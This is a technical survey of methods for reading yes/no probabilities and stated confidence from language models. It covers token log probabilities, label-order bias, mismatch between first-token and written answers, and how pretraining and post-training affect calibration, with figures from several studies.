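Newer models have since replaced the commercial ones in this table, and providers can add or withdraw the feature with any release, so the table is only a guide to the kinds of access that exist. The surest way to find out whether a model offers the feature is to make a single test call. The user should exponentiate the returned log probabilities and check that the results look like probabilities. The value −9999 exponentiates to zero, and software that doesn't check for it will turn every score into exactly 0 or 1.

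A list of 20 tokens usually includes both answers, but the less likely one may be missing when the other has a very high probability. Chen and colleagues had the model answer 1 if a text involved a given moral theme and 0 if it didn't. If both labels were in the top 20, they rescaled the two probabilities as usual. In their example, the log probabilities are −0.36 for "1" and −1.20 for "0", which gives probabilities of 0.697 and 0.301 and a rescaled score of 0.70. If one label was missing, they gave the label that the model wrote a probability of 1.

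In the paper's second example, the model writes "0" with a log probability of −0.01, and "1" is missing. The paper's text gives the final probability of label 1 as 1.0, but its formula gives 0 because the model chose "0".

The rule has little effect on the probabilities. A log probability of −0.01 corresponds to a probability of 0.990, which leaves at most 0.010 for the missing label. The rule affects log odds and rankings more. A probability of exactly 1 has infinite log odds, and all the cases with a missing label end up tied, although their actual log odds may differ widely. It would be better to give the missing label the probability of the 20th token, which is the most it could have. For the chat version of Gemma4-31B, that was 0.000000322 on average in the math test. With a top probability of 0.995, the log odds would be at least 15. This keeps the log odds finite but still doesn't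 rank those cases reliably.

Repeated sampling is a cruder substitute for reading the probability directly. With 23 answers per question, an estimate of P(yes) near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.10. A case with a P(yes) of 0.98 produces 23 yeses in a row 63% of the time, so it often looks identical to a case at 0.999. Because GPT-5 is a reasoning model, its sampled answers may come after hidden reasoning. They would then measure something different from a probability read before any reasoning.

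Some services that hide probabilities let the user change them. OpenAI's interface has a setting called logit_bias, still documented in August 2026, that adds a chosen number to a token's logit before the model picks its next token. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, use it to test whether P(yes) is above a chosen threshold t. Subtracting ln(t / (1 − t)) from the logit of "yes" moves the cutoff for answering "yes" under greedy decoding from 0.5 to t. For example, if the model still writes "yes" after 1.39 is subtracted, P(yes) is at least 0.8.

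The researchers also add 50 to the logits of both answer tokens to stop the model from writing anything else. This leaves the difference between the two logits unchanged. They checked the method with 4,000 queries to four open-weight models, whose true probabilities they could see. Every output was one of the two permitted labels and fell on the correct side of the threshold.

Repeating the query with different thresholds narrows down the score of a single case. If the search starts with log odds between −15 and 15, each call halves the range, so eight calls leave a range about 0.12 wide. Doing this for every case in a large dataset takes many calls. Plaud and colleagues show that one call per case is enough to estimate averages over a dataset, such as the calibration error, without recovering any individual score.

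### Choosing and swapping the labels

A prompt can ask for labels other than "yes" and "no", such as "true" or "false", 1 or 0, or A or B with the meaning of each letter spelled out. It helps if each label is a single token, because the whole answer then takes up one position. A and B were single tokens in all four models that Plaud and colleagues used, but a model may give one letter a higher probability regardless of what it stands for.

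The researchers measured this preference by swapping the letters. They asked whether a statement was true, once with A for true and B for false, and once the other way round. A model with no preference would give "true" the same probability both times. The average change, in percentage points, was:

| Model | Change after swapping A and B |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 |
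| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.0 |

These are small models from 2024, and larger or newer ones may do better. But a change of 23 points would turn a probability of 0.60 into 0.83, and a single reading would not show it.

Plaud and colleagues dealt with the model's preference for a letter by choosing the order of the options at random for each question. Across a dataset, the preference then helps "true" about as often as it hurts it. Each individual score is still too high or too low, which matters when someone uses the scores to choose which cases to look at first. Asking every question in both orders and averaging the scores corrects the individual scores too, but requires running the model twice per question.

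Averaging the log odds is slightly better than averaging the probabilities. Suppose the evidence for "true" contributes log odds of 1.0 and the model's preference for A adds 0.6. When A stands for "true", the log odds are 1.6 and the probability is 0.83. When B stands for "true", they are 0.4 and 0.60. The average log odds are 1.0, which gives the correct probability of 0.73, while the average of the two probabilities is 0.72. Both averages always fall on the same side of 0.5, but averaging the probabilities moves the score closer to 0.5, and the shift grows with the size of the preference.

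Swapping the letters cancels a preference for the letter A and a preference for the first option together, because A always came first in these prompts, so it doesn't show which one the model has. It also doesn't correct for a tendency to affirm whatever the question claims, which Huang found in one GPT model even with neutral labels, because a model with that tendency favors "true" in both orders. Only reversing the question can expose that tendency. "Yes" and "no" have the same problem, since swapping their meanings would make the instructions absurd.

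No pair of labels is best for every model and task. A user with about a hundred cases whose correct answers are known can try two or three pairs and compare their AUROC. This takes little compute because each reading needs only one run of the model and one token.

### Answers longer than one token

Some natural labels take several tokens. The probability of such a label is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. For "not guilty", the user multiplies the probability of "not" by the probability of "guilty" given "not". Reading only the first token would be a mistake, because "not" could also begin "not enough evidence".

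Longer labels have another problem, which *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described for multiple-choice questions. A model spreads its probability over every way of expressing an answer. If the right answer is a computer, "computer" and "PC" both get some of the probability, but only one is listed as an option. A wrong option with no common synonyms can then score higher than the right one.

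Their correction divides the probability of each option by the probability it would have in the same kind of task without the particular question:

score(option) = P(option | question) / P(option | task wording alone)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the right option, "whirlpool bath", a probability of 0.02 and a wrong one, "puddle", 0.03. The wrong option scores higher. With the question removed, the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.006. Dividing each original probability by the one without the question gives 20 for "whirlpool bath" and 5 for "puddle", so the right option now scores higher. When the two options are "yes" and "no", this division amounts to subtracting the model's constant lean towards one answer from the log odds.

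This competition affects yes/no questions less, because there are fewer ways to say yes or no and the user can add up their probabilities, as in step 4. Synonyms with a different first word are easier to miss. If a model tends to open with "Correct" when a claim is true and "No" when it is false, its scores will be too low if the yes list contains only versions of "yes". Printing the ten most probable tokens for a few dozen cases will usually reveal any missing synonyms.

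The answer also doesn't have to come first in the reply. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to label a text for five moral themes in one structured reply, and read a probability at the position of each label. On Reddit comments, this classified the themes better than asking about each one separately. Each later probability depends on the labels already written, so changing the order of the themes could change the scores. In their tests, however, the AUROC varied by only about 0.01 across five orders.

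### When the first token is not the answer

The most serious objection to reading P(yes) from the first token is that the model may go on to write a different answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this on six open-weight chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. For each multiple-choice question, they recorded the option letter with the highest first-token probability and the option the model chose in its full written reply, as identified by a separately trained classifier.

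On 414 survey questions about public issues, the first-token answer differed from the written answer in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Many of the differences came from refusals. The smallest Llama 2 refused about half of the questions in writing, while the first-token method still recorded an opinion. Other replies opened with a preamble such as "Sure". Stricter instructions, such as telling the model to start with a single letter, reduced the mismatch in five of the six models but didn't eliminate it.

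The two answers also differed on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) added Google's Gemma 7B, which had the highest mismatch of all the models. The Gemma figures below come from that paper, and the others come from *My Answer is C*.

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
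| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 50.8% | 30.2% |

The two methods were about equally accurate when the mismatch was small, but the first-token method was less accurate when it was large. For Gemma, where the mismatch was large, it scored only a little above the 25% expected from guessing. Gemma usually began its replies by repeating the word "Answer:", so the letters shared only the remaining probability at the first token. Both papers take the highest-scoring letter, however little probability the letters have in total. Recording the answer mass is meant to detect cases where that total is small.

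In *Look at the Text*, shuffling the answer options changed the written answers less often than the first-token answers for Gemma 7B and both Llama 2 models, and equally often for Mistral 7B. For the two models with a mismatch above 50%, the written answers favored particular letters less than the first-token answers did, even after the researchers applied PriDe, a method designed to remove such preferences, to the first-token answers.

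On the survey questions, some of this steadiness in the written answers may come from refusals, since a model that refuses every version of a question is perfectly consistent. Refusals can't explain much on MMLU, where they were rarer. Reading the letters at the wrong position explains at most part of the difference. When the researchers read them at the second token for Llama 2, which always starts with a space, and at the third token for Gemma, the first-token method became slightly more robust, but the written answers still did better.

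These results are a good reason to check the first token of an unfamiliar chat model before relying on it. They don't show that P(yes) is unreliable in general, because the models date from 2023 and early 2024, the questions had several options instead of two, and the mismatch was only about 10% in the models that followed the format well.

### Making the answer come first

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) distinguishes two ways the first token can mislead. The reply may start with something other than a label, as in "I believe the answer is A", or with a token that only looks like a label, as in "A possible answer could be C". In a yes/no task, the second problem occurs when a reply starts with "No doubt about it", which means yes. The answer mass reveals the first problem but not the second, because "No" counts towards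 it.

The paper's remedy is to write the start of the reply for the model. If the reply already contains "The answer is", the next token should be the label and is unlikely to begin a preamble or a phrase like "No doubt". The "Answer:" in the *ALMANACS* prompt serves the same purpose. To start the reply this way, the user must be able to add text to the model's turn, which is always possible with open-weight models but not with every commercial service.

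Another common remedy is to constrain the output by blocking every token except the permitted labels. This guarantees a usable reply, but it doesn't improve P(yes), because blocking the other tokens and dividing by what remains is the same arithmetic as the rescaling in step 5. In the earlier example with 0.0004 for "Yes" and 0.0001 for "No", a constrained model would write "Yes" 80% of the time, and the score would be as doubtful as before. The logit_bias method forces an answer in the same way and also hides the answer mass. Writing the start of the reply, however, makes the network compute new probabilities from a new passage.

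Neither remedy shows whether the mismatch persists in today's models. The Gemma4-31B measurements from 2026 come closest, although they concern math problems and not yes/no questions. Forcing the chat version to start with its 20th choice of token instead of its first left its solutions right about as often, despite the enormous gap in probability. Before post-training, the model had spread its probability more evenly, and its accuracy fell when it started with less likely tokens. So in a modern chat model, a very high first-token probability may reflect only a habit of opening replies in a certain way, and it is evidence about the answer only when the first token is the answer.

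### Checking for a mismatch

Mismatches are most likely on sensitive topics, where a model may refuse, and with prompts that leave room for a preamble. Sample answers in the prompt are also risky. In *My Answer is C*, the first-token method gave C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 when a format example ended in "Answer: C", compared with 32% when the instruction was to start with a letter. A yes/no prompt with a single example ending in "yes" could have a similar effect.

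To check whether P(yes) matches the model's written answers, a user can have the model write full replies to about 200 of the real cases, using greedy decoding to avoid differences from random sampling. A person or a second model then sorts the replies into yes, no, refusal and unclear, and the user compares them with P(yes) at a cutoff of 0.5. If none of the 200 disagree, the true mismatch rate is probably below 1.5%. If more than a few disagree, reading them usually shows whether the cause is a preamble, a refusal or a token missing from the lists. Preambles and missing tokens are easy to fix.

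How to treat refusals depends on what the score is for. The smallest Llama 2 refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, yet its first-token probabilities still produced an answer to each. A study of what users of that model would see should count those cases as refusals, but the score may still be useful for sorting documents, as long as it separates true cases from false ones on examples with known answers.

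## Whether the probability of "yes" matches how often the model is right

Training a model only to predict text often makes its probabilities match how often it is right. The match usually gets worse when developers turn the model into an assistant.

### Why predicting text can give honest probabilities

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model predicts each next token of real text. Its penalty at each step, the cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that 70% of the passages that look alike to the model continue with "yes" and 30% with "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of p, its average penalty is

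loss = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The loss is 0.76 at p = 0.9 and 0.69 at p = 0.5. It is lowest, 0.61, at p = 0.7, so the model does best by giving the true share. The same holds for any other share.

No real model minimizes its loss perfectly, but a model can be calibrated without doing so. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) consider a model that is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident. Lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind reduces its loss, and they assume that pretraining finds any adjustment that is easy to learn. An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer. A model can do this for one-word answers because its next-token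 probabilities already contain that prediction.

They tested the argument on open trivia and math questions, in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence. Even those with under a billion parameters were well calibrated.

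### Common answers and true answers

The loss rewards a match with text, and text differs from the world in systematic ways. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. It also cites a 2022 survey in which about 10% of American adults said the Earth is flat. A model that reproduced public opinion would give "yes" a probability of about 0.1 when asked whether the Earth is flat, far more than the evidence supports.

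The share of writers who agree with a claim can also be lower than the probability that the claim is true. If 70% of a large group of judges say "yes" and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is almost certainly right, so 0.7 is too low a probability.

Calibration is also a property of a whole set of questions. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to many claims about geography, 90% of which are true, and to equally many about tax law, 50% of which are true. Across both subjects, 70% of the claims are true, so the model looks calibrated. But an accountant who asks only about tax law gets scores that are too high.

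Exam questions favor good calibration because the answer that follows a question in a textbook or answer key is usually correct, so predicting the text is nearly the same as predicting the correct answer. Much of the evidence for good calibration comes from such questions, and it may not carry over to questions about a company's emails or a programmer's unfinished code.

### Asking a model whether its own answer is true

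The best-known early study of these probabilities is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested four base models at Anthropic with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse, because the models chose that option too rarely.

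The size effect differs from what Nakkiran and colleagues found, possibly because small models do poorly with the lettered format. Sampling free-form answers avoids this problem.

Kadavath and colleagues then turned multiple-choice questions into true/false ones. They gave the model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and ended the prompt where the letter should come. They paired each question once with its correct answer and once with a randomly chosen wrong answer, so half of the proposed answers were true. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated here too, except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

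Their main method, P(True), applies the same prompt to answers that the model wrote itself:

1. Sample an answer to the question at a temperature of 1.
2. Show the model the question again with that answer as the proposal.
3. Read the probability of "true" at the point where the reply starts.

P(True) is P(yes) when the question is whether a given answer is correct. The researchers tried it on trivia, arithmetic, story completion, math word problems and short computer programs.

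The true/false test worked less well on a model's own answers than on ready-made options. Without worked examples, P(True) was usually close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. A likely reason is that a model's own mistakes are plausible to it, while a random wrong option often isn't. Consistent with this, models of every size were better at separating right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. Putting 20 worked examples in the prompt gave reasonable calibration but did much less for AUROC, since the scores already ranked the answers about as well without the examples.

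Showing the model several of its own attempts helped more on short answers than on programs and math solutions, which are longer and harder to compare. In the paper's example, the question is who was the third president of the United States, and the prompt lists five sampled answers: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington. The model then has to judge whether Monroe is correct. The list includes the right answer, Jefferson, and shows that it came up twice.

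Larger models were generally better at judging their own answers. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right more often than answers in general, and the gap was wider for larger models. The Brier score did not always show this trend, because almost all of the smallest models' programs were wrong. A model can get an excellent Brier score on such a set by giving every program a probability near zero.

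### Weaker results on new tasks

The same researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. They called the predicted probability P(IK), for "I know". It comes from an extra output added to the network, not from the probability of a word. For training, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question to measure how often the model was right. The table shows the largest model's results after training on trivia alone and after training on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming.

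| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Math word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the trivia-trained model ranked questions very well, but its probabilities were far off until it had trained on arithmetic too. On story completion, its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 that a constant 0.5 would get, because it gave low probabilities to nearly everything. Math word problems were new to both versions. The Brier scores on those problems look better than they should, because the model got most of them wrong and a low probability therefore usually produced a small error.

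### What post-training does to the probabilities

The most widely cited comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It plots the probability that GPT-4 gave to each option on part of MMLU, an academic multiple-choice test, against how often options given that probability were correct. The pretrained model was close to the diagonal line that marks perfect calibration, but the post-trained model was clearly off it.

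The likely explanation is that reinforcement learning has a different target from pretraining. Suppose again that "yes" is right for 70% of the questions that look alike to the model, and that the model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it writes "yes" with probability p, its average reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This is highest at p = 1. The loss in pretraining favored 0.7, but the reward favors always giving the best guess.

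Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, which keeps the probability below 1. In the standard form of this penalty, with strength β, the best result for the model is

new log odds = old log odds + (r_yes − r_no) / β

Here r_yes and r_no are the average rewards for writing each word, 0.7 and 0.3 in the example. With β at 0.1, a calibrated P(yes) of 0.7 becomes 0.99, and a calibrated 0.6 becomes 0.92. A value of 0.5 doesn't change. Real training is more complicated, but the formula shows how a modest preference can become near-certainty.

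Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B, and the results fit this explanation. The first was the base model, and the second had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example replies using the same loss as pretraining. The third had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two replies. The DPO version was badly calibrated, and the other two were better. Across the wider set of assistant models they tested, poor calibration was usually overconfidence.

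But fine-tuning on examples can also make models overconfident. *BaseCal* (2026) cites earlier studies that found this after instruction tuning as well as after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The finding is compatible with the theory. Wagner and Abend note that developers select the example replies to be helpful, so the replies don't follow the same distribution as ordinary text. A model that closely matches a collection of confident, mostly correct answers can still be too confident on harder questions.

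Reinforcement learning can also raise a token's probability when the token has little to do with success. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* explains that a common training method gives every token in a successful reply the same credit. The most frequent opening word appears in the most successful replies, and its probability rose steadily during training. The opening words were ones like "First" in math solutions, so the result is only indirect evidence about "yes" and "no".

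### How far newer models show the same problem

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested whether the chat format causes poor calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that instruction-tuned models were significantly worse calibrated than base models with any chat template, and they attribute this to post-training. They then showed models a question with an answer, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's. Instruction-tuned models were significantly more confident in the answer when it was in the assistant's turn.

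This matters for P(True). Kadavath and colleagues pointed out that their base models had no explicit way to tell their own text from anyone else's. Chat models do, because markers separate the turns. Putting the proposed answer in the user's message is therefore an easy precaution, although lowering the model's confidence helps only where it was too high.

Stronger models can have a smaller gap between probability and accuracy, even after post-training. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right on 93% of the US medical licensing questions where its answers had an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of the questions where its answers had a similar probability.

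Part of such an improvement follows arithmetically from higher accuracy. A model that gives every answer a probability of 1 and is right 55% of the time has a calibration error of 0.45. If its accuracy rises to 95%, the error falls to 0.05, although the scores are no more informative than before. Good calibration on an easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on harder questions, and researchers comparing models need to report accuracy as well as calibration.

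Developers of the newest commercial models publish little that would show whether the probability of "yes" matches how often the model is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All included results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included calibration.

Recent tests of P(True) give mixed results. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) measured it for four small models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, using two versions of the prompt for some of the models.

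| Model | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.204–0.210 | 0.064–0.080 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.253 | 0.252 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.287–0.289 | 0.272–0.275 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.360–0.370 | 0.320–0.339 |

Only Phi-2 had a better Brier score than a constant prediction of 0.5. For the DeepSeek model, P(True) was still better than two scores based on the probability of the answer's text, but for the smaller Qwen model it was worse than both. No score was best for all four models.

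P(True) failed more seriously on questions about tables of data. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports an AUROC for P(True) of only 0.51 to 0.61 across three models, little better than guessing. For Gemini, the AUROC was 0.507 for P(True) and 0.812 for the confidence the model stated in words. Gemini's output evidently contained some information about which answers were wrong that P(True) did not reflect.

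Written answers can look just as bad, but they are harder to interpret because they don't show P(yes). In *The Riddle of Reflection* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39% of a set of Indian riddles and then judged its own answers with "yes" or "no". It accepted all of its right answers and more than 95% of its wrong ones. A model that couldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would behave this way, but so would a model whose P(yes) was 0.99 for right answers and 0.8 for wrong ones.

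### The objection that these probabilities mean something else

In a position paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Wagner and Abend argue that much of this research addresses the wrong question. They distinguish between the distribution of text, the best response and the probability of an event.

- A model that continues the sentence "The coin landed on" should match how often writers put "heads" there. That share may be well above 60% if people prefer to write about heads.
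- A model that has to predict the next toss should always answer "heads", since no other strategy is right more often. The ideal probability of the word is 1.
- A user who wants to know the chance of heads needs the number 0.6.

Wagner and Abend call the usual diagnosis of miscalibration a "category error". Pretraining fits a model to the distribution of text, and post-training moves it towards the best response, but neither directly trains it to give the probability of an event. On this view, a chat model that gives its best guess a probability of 0.99 when it is right 70% of the time is doing what its training rewarded.

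They recommend having the model write the probability in its answer, because even a model that is trying to be accurate can then report 0.6. They don't claim that today's models do this well, and they accept one alternative, training a separate probability estimator.

The argument explains the direction of the errors well. But researchers can measure whether a score matches how often the model is right, whatever the training was for. Base models weren't trained to judge whether exam answers are true either, yet on several tests their probabilities closely matched how often they were right.

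### Coins, dice and marbles

The difference is easy to see in games of chance, because the correct probabilities are known. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten instructions such as "Flip a coin", five times each. They then repeated the test with wording that asked for a fair or random choice. The table gives the average probability that GPT-4.1 assigned to the answer it wrote.

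| Instruction | Correct probability | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1, told to be fair or random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Roll a die | 0.167 | 0.96 | 0.924 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Pick a playing card | 0.019 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| Spin a roulette wheel | 0.026 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

GPT-4.1 wrote "heads" on all ten coin flips and "4" on all ten die rolls. Every answer was a valid outcome, so the model had interpreted the instructions correctly. The extra wording usually moved the probabilities in the right direction, but by far too little.

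The DeepSeek figures call for more caution because the reported probabilities may not be the ones that produced the answers. That model also wrote "4" on each of the five plain die rolls, but the reported probability of its answer averaged only about 0.3. At that probability, it would write "4" all five times less than 1% of the time.

A coin flip is an odd test of a yes/no score because the instruction asks the model to name an outcome, and "heads" is a good reply. A model could give the word "heads" a probability of 1 and still answer correctly if someone asked for the chance that the coin lands heads, because the probability of the word is not an estimate of that chance.

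In a larger experiment, described in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) created roughly 200,000 short problems with the relevant numbers in the prompt. In one, Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model completes a sentence naming the color of the marble he grabs. The correct probability of red is 99/197, just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%.

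Always choosing the more common color is the best guess, which can explain why GPT-4o favored red so strongly. However, the researchers had told the chat models to match their probabilities to the numbers in the text. Making the best guess also can't justify the patterns in other models. GPT-4o-mini often picked whichever color the prompt mentioned first, regardless of the numbers, and Llama 3.1 8B tended to pick the second. The particular words used also affected the results.

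On the marble problems, the base version of Gemma 2 27B gave the two colors a combined probability of 0.54, and the chat version gave them 1.00. Instruction tuning therefore raised the answer mass, but it also put too much of the probability on one color. Chat models tend to show both effects.

### Scores that are useful without being probabilities of truth

Some uses, such as choosing the most doubtful answers to check, need only a ranking, and post-training can leave the ranking intact. In the reward example, post-training turned 0.6 and 0.7 into 0.92 and 0.99. Both values are now wrong as probabilities, but the second claim still ranks above the first. With enough labelled examples, someone could work out that a score of 0.92 corresponds to a probability of 0.6, and 0.99 to 0.7.

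Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked very badly calibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. For a yes/no question, that means dividing the log odds by 2.5, which turns 0.99 into 0.86 and leaves the order of the cases unchanged. The researchers warned that more intensive training might distort the scores in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

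Correcting scores like this is compatible with Wagner and Abend's position, because a curve fitted to a few hundred labelled cases is a very small version of the separate estimator they allow. The curve uses P(yes) as evidence about the claim, and fitting it to the outcomes estimates how strong that evidence is.

However, a useful ranking isn't guaranteed. Wagner and Abend point out that training for the best response guarantees nothing about the probabilities except which answer gets the highest one. If training pushed every P(yes) to exactly 0 or 1, all the cases at 0 would be tied, as would all the cases at 1. Some models come close to this. In System1-Arena, one open model gave its choice a probability of at least 0.999 on 87% of the questions. Small differences between such scores may still be informative, but rounding easily erases them.

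On tables of data, the ranking itself failed, so a user should measure AUROC on labelled cases before trying to correct the probabilities. Those cases should be of the same kind as the ones the model will judge, because even a model trained to predict its own success on trivia ranked story completions only slightly better than chance.

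## Asking the model to state its confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. A prompt such as "Answer yes or no, then give the probability from 0 to 100 that your answer is correct" might produce the reply "Yes, 80". This works with any model that writes text, including commercial models whose providers don't expose token probabilities.

A stated confidence of 80 refers to the answer the model chose, so it must be converted before it can be compared with P(yes). "Yes, 80" gives the statement a probability of 0.80, and "No, 80" gives it 0.20.

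The number is generated text, so it can hide information just as a written yes or no can. Suppose that after "Yes", the token "80" has a probability of 0.40, "90" has 0.35 and "95" has 0.25. Greedy decoding writes "80", and the reader doesn't see that higher numbers were more likely in total.

Wagner and Abend nevertheless recommend stated confidence, because a model that always gives its best guess can still report a 60% chance.

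### The first experiments

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in arithmetic answers. They collected about 10,000 of its answers to addition and subtraction questions and labelled each one with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. They then tested the fine-tuned model on new kinds of questions.

For comparison, GPT-3 was also fine-tuned to judge its answers as true or false, and the probability of "True", a form of P(yes), was used as the score. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, stated confidence had a better (lower) Brier score than the probability of "True", 0.220 against 0.337. On multiplication and division, the probability of "True" did better, at 0.117 against 0.155. Always giving the same probability, chosen on the training questions, scored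 0.153 on multiplication and division, slightly better than stated confidence.

Assistant models can state their confidence without special training. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested five of them on factual questions and found that the stated confidences were usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. The researchers couldn't get token probabilities for most of these models, so they estimated them by sampling ten answers and taking the share that agreed with the most common one. The table gives the ECE for GPT-4.

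| Questions | Agreement among ten samples | One guess with a stated probability | Four guesses with stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ (school science) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Asking for four guesses helped most on the two harder sets, possibly because listing alternatives leaves less probability for the top guess. The improvement was mainly in calibration. TruthfulQA was the only set where a single stated probability ranked GPT-4's answers clearly better than sampling did.

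*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results. The five models tested mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, and were right much less often than those values implied. GPT-4 did best, but its average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was only 0.627. When it reasoned step by step through grade-school math problems, it gave every answer a confidence of 100% and got 93.6% right. Its ECE was very good, at 0.064, but the scores couldn't help identify the mistakes because they were all the same.

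Xiong and colleagues also found that agreement among samples worked better than stated confidence, the opposite of Tian's result. With five samples, GPT-3.5's average AUROC rose from 0.564 to 0.730. Much of the gain came from the math problems, where AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.927, probably because wrong solutions tend to end in different numbers. It rose only from 0.598 to 0.608 on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, where agreement is less informative because two wrong answers always agree.

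### Bunching at a few high numbers

More recent models still state high confidence in nearly every answer. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small models 524 trivia questions each. On average, 91.7% of the stated values were 95 or higher, although five of the models answered between 59% and 76% of the questions correctly. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never stated a value below 50.

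The AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and all of the information behind it came from the minority of answers with lower stated confidence. Recalibration can't separate the other answers. Mapping 95 to 65 may fix the average, but every answer scored 95 still gets the same new score.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports the same pattern in Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers. The stated values had an AUROC of 0.554. A score based on how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens reached 0.701 on the same questions, so the token probabilities contained information that the stated values did not.

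These experiments used small models and one short prompt. Larger models also cluster their answers, but this harms the ranking less. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on academic, math and misconception questions.

| Model | Most common value | Share of answers with that value | Distinct values used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
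| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 21 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 28 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 19 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 24 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 17 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 15 | 0.74 |

The three most common confidence values accounted for 78% to 92% of each model's answers. These values were also too high. Gemini was right on only 79% of the answers it rated 100, and GPT-5.2 on 85% of those it rated 95.

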